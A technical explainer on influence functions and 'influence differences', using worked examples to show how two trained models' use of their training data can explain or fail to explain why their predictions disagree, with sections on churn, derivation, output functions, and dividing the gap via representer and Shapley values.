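# Influence functions and influence differences: comparing how two trained models use their training data to explain why their predictions disagree

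## What are influence functions, and what does it mean for two models to disagree?

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples were given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed such diagnostics, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, to find data points that have an unusually large effect on a regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method to modern machine learning. The adapted method assigns an influence score to each pair of a training point (an input and its label from the training data) and a query (the input whose prediction needs explaining). An influence difference is one model's score minus another model's score for the same training point and query. It is meant to identify the training data that make the two models' predictions for that query differ.

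Such disagreements occur even between models that look equally good. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives a small example with 100 training points. Each point has two features, each 0 or 1, and its label is positive when exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier, which separates the two classes with a straight line, gets at most 75 of these points right, and four different classifiers reach 75. Two of the four behave as follows.

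| Input | Training points | True label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | − | − | − |
| (0, 1) | 25 | + | + | + |
| (1, 0) | 25 | + | + | − |
| (1, 1) | 25 | − | + | − |

Model A labels the input (1, 0) correctly and (1, 1) incorrectly, and model B does the reverse. The models were trained on the same data and have the same accuracy, which gives no reason to prefer either one, but they disagree on half the points.

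Churn is the share of test inputs on which two models predict different classes. If the 100 points above were the test set, churn would be 50%. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* that churn is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Whenever the models predict different classes, at least one is wrong, so every disagreement is included in at least one model's errors. Churn equals the sum of the error rates in the example above (25% plus 25%), and it is zero when two models make identical mistakes. Two equally accurate models can therefore have churn anywhere from zero to twice their error rate.

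Real networks fall inside that range. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network repeatedly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every run was about 76% accurate, so churn could have been as high as 48%, but it was 15.2%. Much of it fell on images that the models got wrong, but even on correctly classified images it was 5.9%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) takes a rule of thumb from earlier work that churn between runs with different random choices is about equal to the error rate of a single run, provided that the models' probabilities are well calibrated. The rule fits Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, almost perfectly (26.7% error, 26.8% churn), but on ImageNet it predicts churn of about 24%, well above the measured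 15.2%.

Churn measures only changes in label. The prediction gap is more useful for asking why two models differ on a particular query, because it also measures differences that leave the label unchanged. It is model A's output minus model B's output on that query, with the same output function for both, such as the probability of a fixed class or its log-odds. If model A gives a scan a 55% probability of showing a tumour and model B gives it 45%, the gap is 10 percentage points and the labels differ. On another scan, the models might give 95% and 60%, a much larger gap with no change of label. A model's confidence can be defined as the difference between the probabilities of its first and second choices. Bhojanapalli and colleagues show that two models can label an input differently only if the absolute differences between their class probabilities add up to more than the smaller of their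 two confidences. Labels therefore flip most easily where a model is nearly undecided. Near-ties do not account for all of the churn, however, since the probabilities also changed substantially from run to run.

### Where disagreement comes from

The best-studied cause is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested these choices separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, training five networks under each condition on an ordinary processor. When all the choices varied, churn was 8.0%. Fixing the initial parameters lowered it to 5.7%, while fixing the data order (along with the random alterations of the images) left it at 7.9%. Fixing both eliminated it. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with pools of 100 networks in *The Impact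 of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They also found that the initial parameters were the strongest source of conflicting labels on tabular data, though the sources were harder to tell apart on images.

Fixing the random seed does not guarantee identical models when training on a graphics processor. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, networks trained on this hardware with identical initial parameters and data order still had 3.7% churn. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), these small differences can lead two runs of the same configuration to meaningfully different models. This is consistent with *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), by Kwok, Altıntaş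 and colleagues, which found that even extremely small perturbations during the first, chaotic phase of training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. This sensitivity fades quickly as training continues.

Models can also differ in their training procedure, which covers everything that produces a model except the data and the seed, including the architecture, the optimiser and the settings. Koh and Liang, for example, compared two image classifiers, a neural network and a kernel method. A change of procedure can change which inputs models disagree on while barely changing accuracy. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 copies of a smaller network and 50 of a larger one on X-ray images, and mean accuracy was 83.0% and 82.8%. Yet for 5.2% of the images, all copies of one network agreed but the copies of the other did not.

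The remaining cause of disagreement is a change in the training data. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured its effect on nine chemistry benchmarks. They resampled each training set with replacement, so that any two resamples shared about 40% of the original examples, and trained one classifier on each resample. The accuracy of two classifiers differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they predicted different classes for 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules. Most of this disagreement seems to come from the data rather than the random seed. Averaging five networks that shared a resample and differed only in initialisation did not reliably reduce it, whereas averaging five networks trained on different resamples reduced it on every benchmark.

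With the data held fixed, how much models disagree depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned one pretrained language model with five seeds per task. Pairs of runs disagreed on about 5% of the yes-or-no questions in one test and about 21% of the items in another, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Lockfisch and colleagues counted the images on which any of 50 copies of a network disagreed. These made up 1.2% of blood-cell images with one architecture and 50% of breast ultrasounds with another, although nearly all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Such counts are higher than churn because an image is included even if only one of the 50 copies differs from the rest.

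### Deriving the influence function

The data enter a model through its training loss, and the influence function follows from asking how the minimum of that loss moves. Write θ for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training point z, a number that is large when the model fits z badly. With n training points, the training loss is the average

R(θ) = (1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)],

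and training is supposed to end at the parameters θ₀ that make it smallest. Any penalty on large parameters counts as part of L.

Now give one training point z a little extra weight ε. The best parameters shift to θ(ε), the minimiser of R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ), with θ(0) = θ₀. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε·∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term gives H·θ′(0), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at θ₀, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. The second term gives ∇L(z, θ₀), because its other part still carries a factor ε and vanishes. Solving for the shift,

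θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

This says how fast the parameters move as z gains weight. The last step carries the movement over to the query. If f(q, θ) is the model's output on the query q, the chain rule multiplies the movement of the parameters by the sensitivity of the output to the parameters:

I(z, q) = −∇f(q, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

The influence score I(z, q) estimates how fast the output f on q changes as the weight of z increases. Koh and Liang take f to be the loss on a test point, but the derivation only requires f to be differentiable. *IF-CPS* (2026), which studies controllers for physical machines, applies the same formula to outputs other than the loss.

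Read from right to left, the formula follows the steps of the derivation. The training gradient ∇L(z, θ₀) points in the direction that makes the model fit z worse, and the minus sign reverses it because extra weight on z moves the parameters towards fitting z better. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move little in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving further would raise the loss on the other training points too much, and they move much further in flat directions. The query gradient ∇f(q, θ₀) then picks out the part of the movement that affects the output on q. If the parameters move only in directions to which that output is insensitive, the score is zero, however far they move.

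The inverse Hessian can change whether a training example appears helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang tested what happens without it, on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Since no pixel has a negative value, the formula without the Hessian counts any two images as at least somewhat similar, so every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. With the Hessian included, many of those 7s turned out to be harmful.

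The sign of a score depends on the choice of output and on the paper's convention. If f is the probability of a class, a positive score means that extra weight on z makes that class more likely. If f is the loss on the query, a positive score means that extra weight on z makes the prediction worse, so helpful points have negative scores (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus sign because it estimates the effect of reducing a point's weight. Scale also varies. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) places the weight inside the average, which divides every score by n. These differences matter little for ranking a single model's training points, provided that the reader knows what a positive score means. Subtracting one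 model's scores from another's makes sense only if both follow the same convention.

### Removing a point

Most users of influence functions want to know the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a model's output when one training point is removed and the model is retrained. In the notation above, every point starts with weight 1/n, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n, and the predicted effect is −I(z, q)/n. This prediction is a linear extrapolation from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n.

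A model with one parameter shows how accurate the straight-line estimate is. The model predicts a single constant θ, with loss ½(y − θ)², and its training labels are 1, 2 and 6. The best constant is their mean, 3. The Hessian is 1, the training gradient for the label 6 is −3, and the query gradient is 1, so the influence score is 3. With three training points, the predicted effect of removing the 6 is −3/3 = −1. Removing it actually leaves the labels 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5, so the true effect is −1.5. The estimate falls short because of leverage, the degree to which a point determines its own fitted value, which is one third here. For linear regression, Geertsema and Geertsema cite an exact deletion formula from the classical literature, which divides the straight-line estimate by one minus the leverage. This gives −1 ÷ ⅔ = −1.5, the true effect. In a large dataset, the leverage of a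 typical point is tiny and the correction hardly matters. Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training points, retraining without each of the 500 points with the largest scores in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

### Why badly fitted points score high

Logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, makes the formula concrete. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the model give the label y the probability σ(y·θᵀx), where x is the vector of input features and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Take as output the log-odds of the positive class on the query, θᵀx_q, with x_q for the query's features. The influence score becomes

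I(z, q) = y · σ(−y·θᵀx) · x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x.

Koh and Liang give the version for the query's loss, which multiplies this by −y_q · σ(−y_q·θᵀx_q), where y_q is the query's true label. The factor x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x measures how similar the training input is to the query once the Hessian has adjusted for the rest of the data. The factor σ(−y·θᵀx) is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite of the training point's recorded label. It is 0.01 for a point whose recorded label gets 99% probability, and 0.8 for a mislabelled or ambiguous point whose recorded label gets only 20%. If both points are equally similar to the query, the second scores 80 times as high as the first.

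Points with high training loss therefore tend to dominate influence rankings, and Geertsema and Geertsema show that this holds beyond the example. They prove that, for squared-error, logistic and Poisson losses, the influence score equals the residual (the gap between the training point's label and the model's fit) multiplied by how strongly the query's prediction would respond to a change in that label. A point that the model fits perfectly gets a score of zero, even if the prediction depends heavily on its label. This is correct for a measure of the effect of weight, since giving more weight to a point that already fits changes nothing, but a low score is not evidence that the model learned nothing from the point.

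### Computing the scores

Computing the formula directly is impractical for a neural network. With p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, or a trillion for a network of a million parameters, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid forming the Hessian. For each query, they compute one vector, s = H⁻¹∇f(q, θ₀), and then score each training point by taking the inner product of s with that point's gradient. They find s using Hessian-vector products. The product of H and a vector v is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move along v. Software can compute this product directly, for one training point, in about the time an ordinary gradient takes. An iterative solver starts with a guess for s, multiplies it by H, compares the result with the query gradient, and corrects the guess until the two agree. The conjugate gradient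 method uses the full training set at every step. A variant that takes less computation, often called LiSSA, uses a random training point (or a small batch) at each step and averages over several repeats. In both cases, memory use grows with p rather than p².

The derivation assumes that training has converged, so that θ₀ is the minimum and the gradient there is zero. It also assumes that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which guarantees that H has an inverse. Neural networks usually satisfy neither assumption. The assumptions also limit which disagreements can arise. When they hold, every seed leads to the same parameters, so two runs of one training procedure on one dataset would have a prediction gap of zero on every query. Only a change in the data or the procedure could make them disagree. *Model Agreement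 via Anchoring* (2026) notes that runs of the same procedure on identical data can disagree only if the model class is not convex and training involves randomness. The influence formula's guarantee no longer holds in that setting.

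## What does the difference between two influence scores measure?

Suppose that two models, A and B, both meet the assumptions of the derivation, so that each is at the minimum of its own training loss. Write f_A(q) and f_B(q) for their outputs on a query q, with one output function for both. The prediction gap is

D(q) = f_A(q) − f_B(q),

and the influence difference for a training point z is

ΔI(z, q) = I_A(z, q) − I_B(z, q).

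(A metric for graph neural networks has the same name, but it compares the influence of nodes in the input graph, not of training points.)

The influence difference is the rate at which the prediction gap changes when z gains weight in the training of both models. To prove this, add the extra weight ε on z to both training losses and let each model move to its new minimum. Both outputs now depend on ε, and so does the gap:

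D(q, ε) = f_A(q, θ_A(ε)) − f_B(q, θ_B(ε)).

At ε = 0, the derivatives of the two terms on the right are, by definition, I_A(z, q) and I_B(z, q), so dD/dε = I_A(z, q) − I_B(z, q) = ΔI(z, q). If A has the higher output, a positive influence difference means that more weight on z would widen the gap and less weight would narrow it. Removing z from both training sets should change the gap by about −ΔI(z, q)/n.

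The same result follows from a more general definition. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) define influence scores for any smooth function of a fitted model's parameters, and use them to test whether dropping a few data points would overturn the conclusion of an economics study. Two models that share a training set can count as one larger model whose parameters are those of A and B together, and the prediction gap is a smooth function of those parameters. The influence difference is then the influence score of the gap, so what Broderick and colleagues prove about influence scores applies to it.

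The two models need not share any parameters. Each model has one score per training point, so a neural network and a kernel method can be compared point by point. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park et al., 2022) relies on this to compare training procedures. It uses datamodels, which are linear models fitted on many retrainings to predict an output from which training points were included. The comparison requires both models to have the same training set. If z is in A's training set but not in B's, the formula still gives B a score, but that score describes the effect of adding z, so the subtraction compares the effects of two different changes.

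### A worked example

An example with three training points shows what we can and cannot learn from an influence difference. Each point (u, v, y) has two features, u and v, and a label y. The points are P1 = (1, 0, 1), P2 = (1, 1, 1) and P3 = (0, 1, −1). Model A predicts a·u and model B predicts b·v, both fitted by least squares without an intercept.

The coefficient of such a regression is the sum of each input times its label, divided by the sum of the squared inputs. This gives a = (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and b = (1 − 1)/2 = 0. At the query u = v = 1, A predicts 1 and B predicts 0, so the prediction gap is 1.

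For a regression with one coefficient, Broderick and colleagues give the influence of a point on the coefficient as its input times its residual, divided by the sum of squared inputs. In their convention every point starts with weight 1, so a score is one nth of I(z, q) and the predicted effect of removal is simply the score with its sign reversed. The table uses that scale. (In the notation above, the influence differences are three times as large: 0, −1.5 and +1.5.)

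| Point | A's score | B's score | Influence difference | Gap after removal, estimated | Gap after removal, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| P3 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All of A's scores are zero because A fits P1 and P2 exactly, and P3 has no effect on a, since its u = 0. For B, P1 has no effect because its v = 0, while P2 pulls the coefficient up and P3 pulls it down with equal strength.

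Retraining without P3 or P2 changes the gap in the estimated direction, but by twice the estimated amount. Without P3, b rises to 1, both models predict 1, and the gap closes, whereas the linear estimate leaves a gap of 0.5. Without P2, b falls to −1 and the gap widens to 2, whereas the estimate is 1.5. A's coefficient stays at 1 in both cases. The estimated changes are too small because they don't account for leverage, as in the one-parameter example earlier. P2 and P3 each have a leverage of one half in model B, and dividing the estimated change of 0.5 by one minus the leverage gives the true change of 1.

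P1, like P3, contributes to the disagreement, even though its influence difference is zero. P1's label is half the reason that A predicts 1. If the label were −1 instead of 1, a would fall to 0, both models would predict 0, and the gap would disappear. P1's influence difference is zero because A already fits it exactly, so giving it more or less weight changes nothing.

The first half is doubtful too. P3 had the same weight in the training of both models, and the difference between them is that A uses u and B uses v. The influence difference shows that removing P3 would bring the models' predictions closer together. That is useful to know, but it does not explain how the predictions came to differ.

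The distinction matters most for models that differ only in their random seed. In *TRAK*, which introduces a method for tracing predictions to training data, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out that training data cannot, by definition, explain differences between such models. Influence differences between them can still be large, but these measure how the gap between the models' predictions would respond to a change in the data, even though no difference in the data created that gap.

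Influence differences also don't measure the size of the gap. At the query u = 0, v = 1, both models predict 0, so there is no gap. A's scores are still all zero, and B's are the same as before because v is still 1. The influence differences are therefore 0, −0.5 and +0.5, as they were when the gap was 1.

Linear estimates for single points can be summed to estimate the effect of removing a group. Broderick and colleagues use these sums to search for the smallest group whose removal would reverse a result. They sort the scores and drop points, starting with the largest effect in the desired direction, until the predicted change is big enough. In a study of 16,500 Mexican households, the estimated effect of access to microcredit on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight. One household had a score of size 4.95, enough to reverse the sign, and refitting without it gave an estimate of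 +0.4.

The same search could be used to look for the fewest points whose removal would close a prediction gap. It would fail in the three-point example, even though removing P3 alone closes the gap, because P3 is the only point with a positive influence difference and its predicted effect is only half the gap. Each point in that example has far more leverage than a typical point in a large dataset, but the example shows that a search based on linear estimates can miss a group of points whose removal would close the gap.

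### Why both models need the same output function

The derivation assumes that the gap is a difference between two values of one function. Common ways of scoring training points for a single model can break this condition. For example, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) scores training points by their effect on the loss for whichever label the model predicted. This is sensible for explaining one model's decision. But suppose that A labels a photograph "cat", B labels it "dog", and extra weight on z would move both models towards "cat" by the same amount. This method scores z as supporting A's prediction and opposing B's, so subtracting the scores gives a large difference even though both models respond to z identically.

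Using the true label for both models solves that problem, but if the output is the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the true label, the gradient on the query is still scaled by a factor that depends on how confident the model is. Park and colleagues use the log-odds m = log(p/(1 − p)) instead, and show that the loss equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −(1 − p), so the gradient of the loss on the query is the gradient of the log-odds times −(1 − p).

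The factor has size 0.01 for a model that gives the true label a probability of 0.99, and size 0.40 for a model that gives it 0.60. Suppose A is the first model, B is the second, and z has a score of 1 in both when the output is the log-odds. The influence difference is then zero. If the output is the loss instead, A's score is −0.01 and B's is −0.40, so the influence difference is 0.39, which comes entirely from the models' difference in confidence.

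The figure of 0.39 correctly reflects that extra weight on z would reduce B's loss more than A's, since B's loss has more room to fall. But A's scores are so small that the influence differences are close to B's scores with the sign reversed, so ranking them reveals little about how the two models use their data differently. Measuring influence on probabilities has a similar drawback, because the scores are scaled by p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for the confident model and 0.24 for the other.

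For a single model, this choice would not affect the ranking of training points. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that replacing an output with a strictly increasing function of it leaves a model's exact influence ranking unchanged. The result does not carry over to differences, because the function can have a different slope at each model's output and so rescale the two models' scores by different factors. Suppose that two training points have log-odds scores of 4 and 2 in model A, and 2 and 1 in model B. The influence differences are 2 and 1. If the output is log p instead, with the same confidences as before, A's scores become 0.04 and 0.02, B's become 0.80 and 0.40, and the influence differences become −0.76 and −0.38. Each model still ranks the points in the same order, but both differences have changed sign and their order has reversed.

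When models A and B predict different classes, the most direct output to use is the margin between those classes, which is the log-probability of A's predicted class minus the log-probability of B's. Computed in each model, the margin is positive for A and negative for B, and it would be zero for a model that gave both classes equal probability. The margin equals the difference between the two classes' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, so its gradient is not scaled by the model's confidence.

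Two models can give the true class the same log-odds and still predict different labels. If a photograph shows a dog, A might give "cat" 0.6, "fox" 0.2 and "dog" 0.2, while B gives "cat" 0.2, "fox" 0.6 and "dog" 0.2. The gap in their log-odds for "dog" is zero, but the margin between "cat" and "fox" is 1.10 for A and −1.10 for B, a gap of 2.20. A single logit is also a poor choice of measure, because adding a constant to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the level of any one logit isn't comparable between models.

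Even using the margin as the output function does not remove every effect of confidence, because badly fitted training points tend to score higher whatever the output function. That effect should stay, since it reflects how much each model would actually change.

Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of output affects the scores and ranking of training points within one model, a regularised logistic regression on small images of clothing. They computed the exact change in each output after a training step on each candidate point, so the scores had no approximation error. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking based on the query's loss had a τ of 0.75 with the ranking based on the margin over the strongest competing class, and 0.41 with the ranking based on the true class's logit. Only 57% of the logit-based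 scores had the same sign as the loss-based scores.

A test on a language model shows why influence has to be measured on the output where the two models disagree. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 5,000 science questions. Of these, 500 had wrong answers and another 500 had explanations taken from other questions, on the same subject and topic where possible. They then used several gradient-based methods to find the corrupted examples. For the wrong answers, outputs based on the answer token reached an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect and chance is 0.10, while the loss on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for the wrong explanations, where one method scored 0.60 with the explanation's loss and 0.24 with the answer's margin. So if two language models give different final answers, averaging the loss over the whole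 response is likely to dilute the relevant signal.

The margin is not always the best choice. When Li and colleagues searched for mislabelled images, influence functions did best with the margin (an average precision of 0.59, against 0.54 with the loss), but TracIn, a method that adds up gradient products from several stages of training, did best with the logit. But for comparing two models, the margin has the advantage of measuring their disagreement directly.

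The two sets of scores must also come from the same kind of hypothetical retraining. In the clothing experiment, a ranking based on a single gradient step was almost uncorrelated with one based on the inverse Hessian (τ = 0.04). If A's scores came from one calculation and B's from the other, their differences would mostly reflect the change of method.

### Comparing whole lists of scores

A dataset of 50,000 points gives 50,000 influence differences for each query, so researchers usually want to summarise them. Different summaries discard different information. Suppose that four training points have scores of 6, 2, −3 and −5 in model A. In model B every score is half as large, and in model C the first two scores are swapped.

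| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 3, 1, −1.5, −2.5 | 4, −4, 0, 0 |
| Difference after scaling to unit length | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.46, −0.46, 0, 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.78 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's τ | 1 | 0.67 |
| Overlap of the top point | 100% | 0% |
| Overlap of the top two points | 100% | 100% |

Only the raw difference keeps the units of the prediction gap, so no other measure here predicts how the gap would change. However, it does not show how high or low the two scores are. A difference of 2 can come from z scoring 3 in A and 1 in B, or −1 in A and −3 in B. Giving z more weight raises both models' predictions in the first case and lowers them in the second, so showing the two scores next to their difference is useful.

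The sizes of the raw differences also indicate roughly how much the prediction gap would vary if both models were retrained on fresh samples from the same source. Broderick and colleagues show that, on the scale where each point has weight 1, the square root of the sum of squared influence scores estimates the standard error of the quantity of interest. The same calculation with influence differences estimates the standard error of the prediction gap. The estimate requires independent data points and a large sample, and it includes variation from the data but not from the random seed.

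Scaling each list to unit length discards its overall size and keeps only the pattern. That makes sense if one model responds more strongly to everything, as A does compared with B, and the question is whether the models rely on different points. Shah and colleagues scale their datamodels this way, then subtract the projection of A's list on B's from A's list. This leaves the part of A's pattern that does not lie along B's. However, the projection removes opposite patterns as well as identical ones. If every point had exactly the opposite influence on A and B, nothing would remain after the subtraction, even though the raw differences would be as large as possible for scores of that size.

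Cosine similarity compares the patterns in two lists of scores with one number, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't show which points differ, and a few very large scores can determine its value. It is also undefined if one list is all zeros, as A's is in the three-point example. A's scores can't be ranked either, but the raw differences still correctly identify the points that matter.

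A rank correlation ignores the size of scores, so a few extreme values cannot dominate it, but it also counts every point equally. Park and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a neural network's prediction often depends on only a few training examples. If so, a rank correlation over the full dataset mostly compares the order of points that hardly affect either model's prediction.

Measures of overlap have the opposite bias, since they ignore everything below a cut-off and the order of the points above it. The result can change sharply with the cut-off, as it does for A and C. An overlap score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Han and colleagues compared the lists for a single text classifier, trained on 10,000 examples, before and after deleting a word from the query. In sentiment analysis, the ten most influential examples overlapped by 84% when the deleted word was of medium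 importance and by 65% when it was the word that most supported the prediction. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, deleting the word that most opposed the prediction left an overlap of 33%. Two models whose lists overlap by 65% may therefore differ no more than one model does on two versions of a sentence.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, argue that no single measure is enough. They compared 12 methods of scoring training documents on the same language models, rather than one method on two models, but the statistical problem is similar. They computed rank correlations and also tested whether the difference between two documents' scores under one method could predict which document another method ranked higher. Methods based on plain gradients had negligible rank correlation with a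 method that also used the Hessian, yet each could predict the other's pairwise rankings well. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings barely correlate.

Their pairwise test fits a separate slope for each query, and the slope can be negative, so the test counts a ranking in exactly reverse order as perfectly predictable. If two models' rankings were identical on half the queries and reversed on the rest, their average rank correlation would be zero, but pairwise predictability would be 100%. A reversal is the main thing to detect when explaining why two models disagree, so a pairwise test for that purpose should count it as disagreement.

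### Why influence differences add up to zero

In the three-point example, the influence differences of 0, −0.5 and +0.5 add up to zero while the prediction gap is 1. This is true in general. Add up one model's scores over its training points:

I(z₁, q) + … + I(zₙ, q) = −∇f(q, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z₁, θ₀) + … + ∇L(zₙ, θ₀)].

The sum in brackets is n times the gradient of the training loss, which is zero at the minimum. So each model's scores sum to zero, as Broderick and colleagues note for the estimators they study. If both models have the same training points, their influence differences also sum to zero for every query, however large the gap between their predictions.

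Giving every training point the same extra weight multiplies the training loss by a constant, which does not move its minimum. Neither model changes, so the gap does not change either, and the effects of the individual points on it must sum to zero.

Two models' predictions can differ even when every influence difference is zero. If the same two regressions are trained on only two points, (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), both fit the data perfectly with a = b = 1, so every influence score is zero and removing either point changes neither model. At the query u = 3, v = 0, however, A predicts 3 and B predicts 0. This gap comes entirely from which feature each model uses, and the training data give no basis for choosing between the features because u and v are equal at both points.

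The result depends on how the training loss treats regularisation. Suppose the loss contains a penalty, (λ/2)·‖θ‖², that is separate from the training points' losses. The training points' gradients then balance the penalty's gradient, so they sum to −nλθ₀ instead of zero. A model's scores add up to nλ·∇f(q, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ θ₀, and the influence differences usually have a non-zero sum as well. Extra weight on all the data makes the penalty relatively weaker, so this sum measures how the prediction gap would respond if both models' penalties became weaker, not the gap itself. Koh and Liang avoid this by including a share of the penalty in each point's loss, which makes the total zero again.

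Stopping training before the minimum also leaves a non-zero total. Han and colleagues standardise their scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the total zero whether or not training has converged. If both models' scores have a mean of zero, the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores equals their ordinary correlation.

Influence differences cannot serve as shares of the gap because they cancel and sum to zero. A statement such as "these 100 training points account for 60% of the disagreement" needs a total that equals the disagreement. Adding up only the positive differences does not solve this. In the three-point example, they sum to 0.5 both at the query where the gap is 1 and at the query where there is no gap. Dividing up the gap requires a larger change than a small shift in weight. *Integrated Influence* (2025), for example, accumulates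 each training point's effect along a path from a baseline dataset to the real one.

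## Can the prediction gap be divided among the training points?

Influence differences sum to zero, so they can't serve as shares of the gap. Other methods divide one model's output among its training points, and subtracting B's shares from A's then divides the gap. These methods measure each output from a baseline, such as the output of an untrained network. Write c_A(q) and c_B(q) for the baseline outputs on the query q. A's shares add up to f_A(q) − c_A(q), and B's to f_B(q) − c_B(q), so the differences between their shares add up to

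D(q) − [c_A(q) − c_B(q)].

This total equals the prediction gap D(q) only if both models have the same baseline output on the query. Otherwise, the gap includes the difference between the baselines, which is not attributed to any training point.

### Weighted sums over the training points

The gap is simplest to divide in least-squares regression, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. In the three-point example, where A uses feature u, B uses feature v and the gap is 1, A's prediction is half of P1's label plus half of P2's. B's prediction is half of P2's label plus half of P3's. The labels are 1, 1 and −1, so the points contribute 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to A's prediction, and 0, 0.5 and −0.5 to B's. Subtracting B's contributions from A's gives shares of the gap of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 1. P2 gets no share because its label raises both predictions equally. P1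 gets half of the gap, although its influence difference is zero.

Neural networks have no such formula for labels, but Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove a related result for logits. It has two conditions. The training loss must include a penalty λ‖W‖² on the weights W of the last layer, and training must have reached a point where the gradient is zero. Write h(x) for the features that enter the last layer. Setting the gradient for W to zero and solving for W gives

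logits(q) = Σᵢ αᵢ · h(xᵢ)ᵀh(q), where αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) · ∂L(zᵢ)/∂logits(xᵢ).

Each term is the representer value of one training point. It is large when the point's features resemble the query's and the point's loss still has a large gradient with respect to the logits. A negative value lowers the logit of a class. In one case, a network mistook an antelope for a deer, and Yeh and colleagues found that the training points with the most negative values included images of antelopes labeled as other animals.

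The baseline is a last layer whose weights are all zero, which gives every class the same logit. Both models therefore have a baseline margin of zero, and the differences between their representer values add up to the whole gap between their margins.

The individual shares are less reliable than their total, because αᵢ contains the factor 1/λ. Suppose both regressions in the three-point example use half the squared error as their loss, plus a penalty of λ times the squared coefficient. With λ = 1/3, the gap is 0.5 and the shares of P1, P2 and P3 are 0.25, −0.25 and 0.5. With λ = 1/12, the gap is 0.8 and the shares are 0.4, −1.6 and 2. As λ approaches zero, the gap approaches 1, but the shares of P2 and P3 grow without limit in opposite directions. This happens because model B cannot fit either point, so their residuals stay large while the formula divides them by a shrinking λ. If two models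 use different penalties, the differences between their representer values may mostly reflect the difference in penalties.

Many networks have no such penalty. For these, Yeh and colleagues fit a new, penalised last layer that imitates the original's outputs. On CIFAR-10 the imitation's probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the original's, but most of the probabilities were near 0 or 1, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well they match on near-ties, where labels flip most easily. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that representer values also depend only on the features in the final layer. They don't account for how the training data shaped those features, which may be the main difference between A and B.

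### Shapley values

Data Shapley takes its formula from game theory, where it divides the reward of a joint project among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, use it to divide a model's performance among its training points, but it works equally well for the output on one query. Let V(S) be the output after training on a subset S of the data, and V(∅) the output with no data. The share of point i is

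φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. An equivalent procedure is to add the points one at a time in random order, retrain after each addition, and average the change that each point makes over all orders. The shares sum to V(all data) − V(∅).

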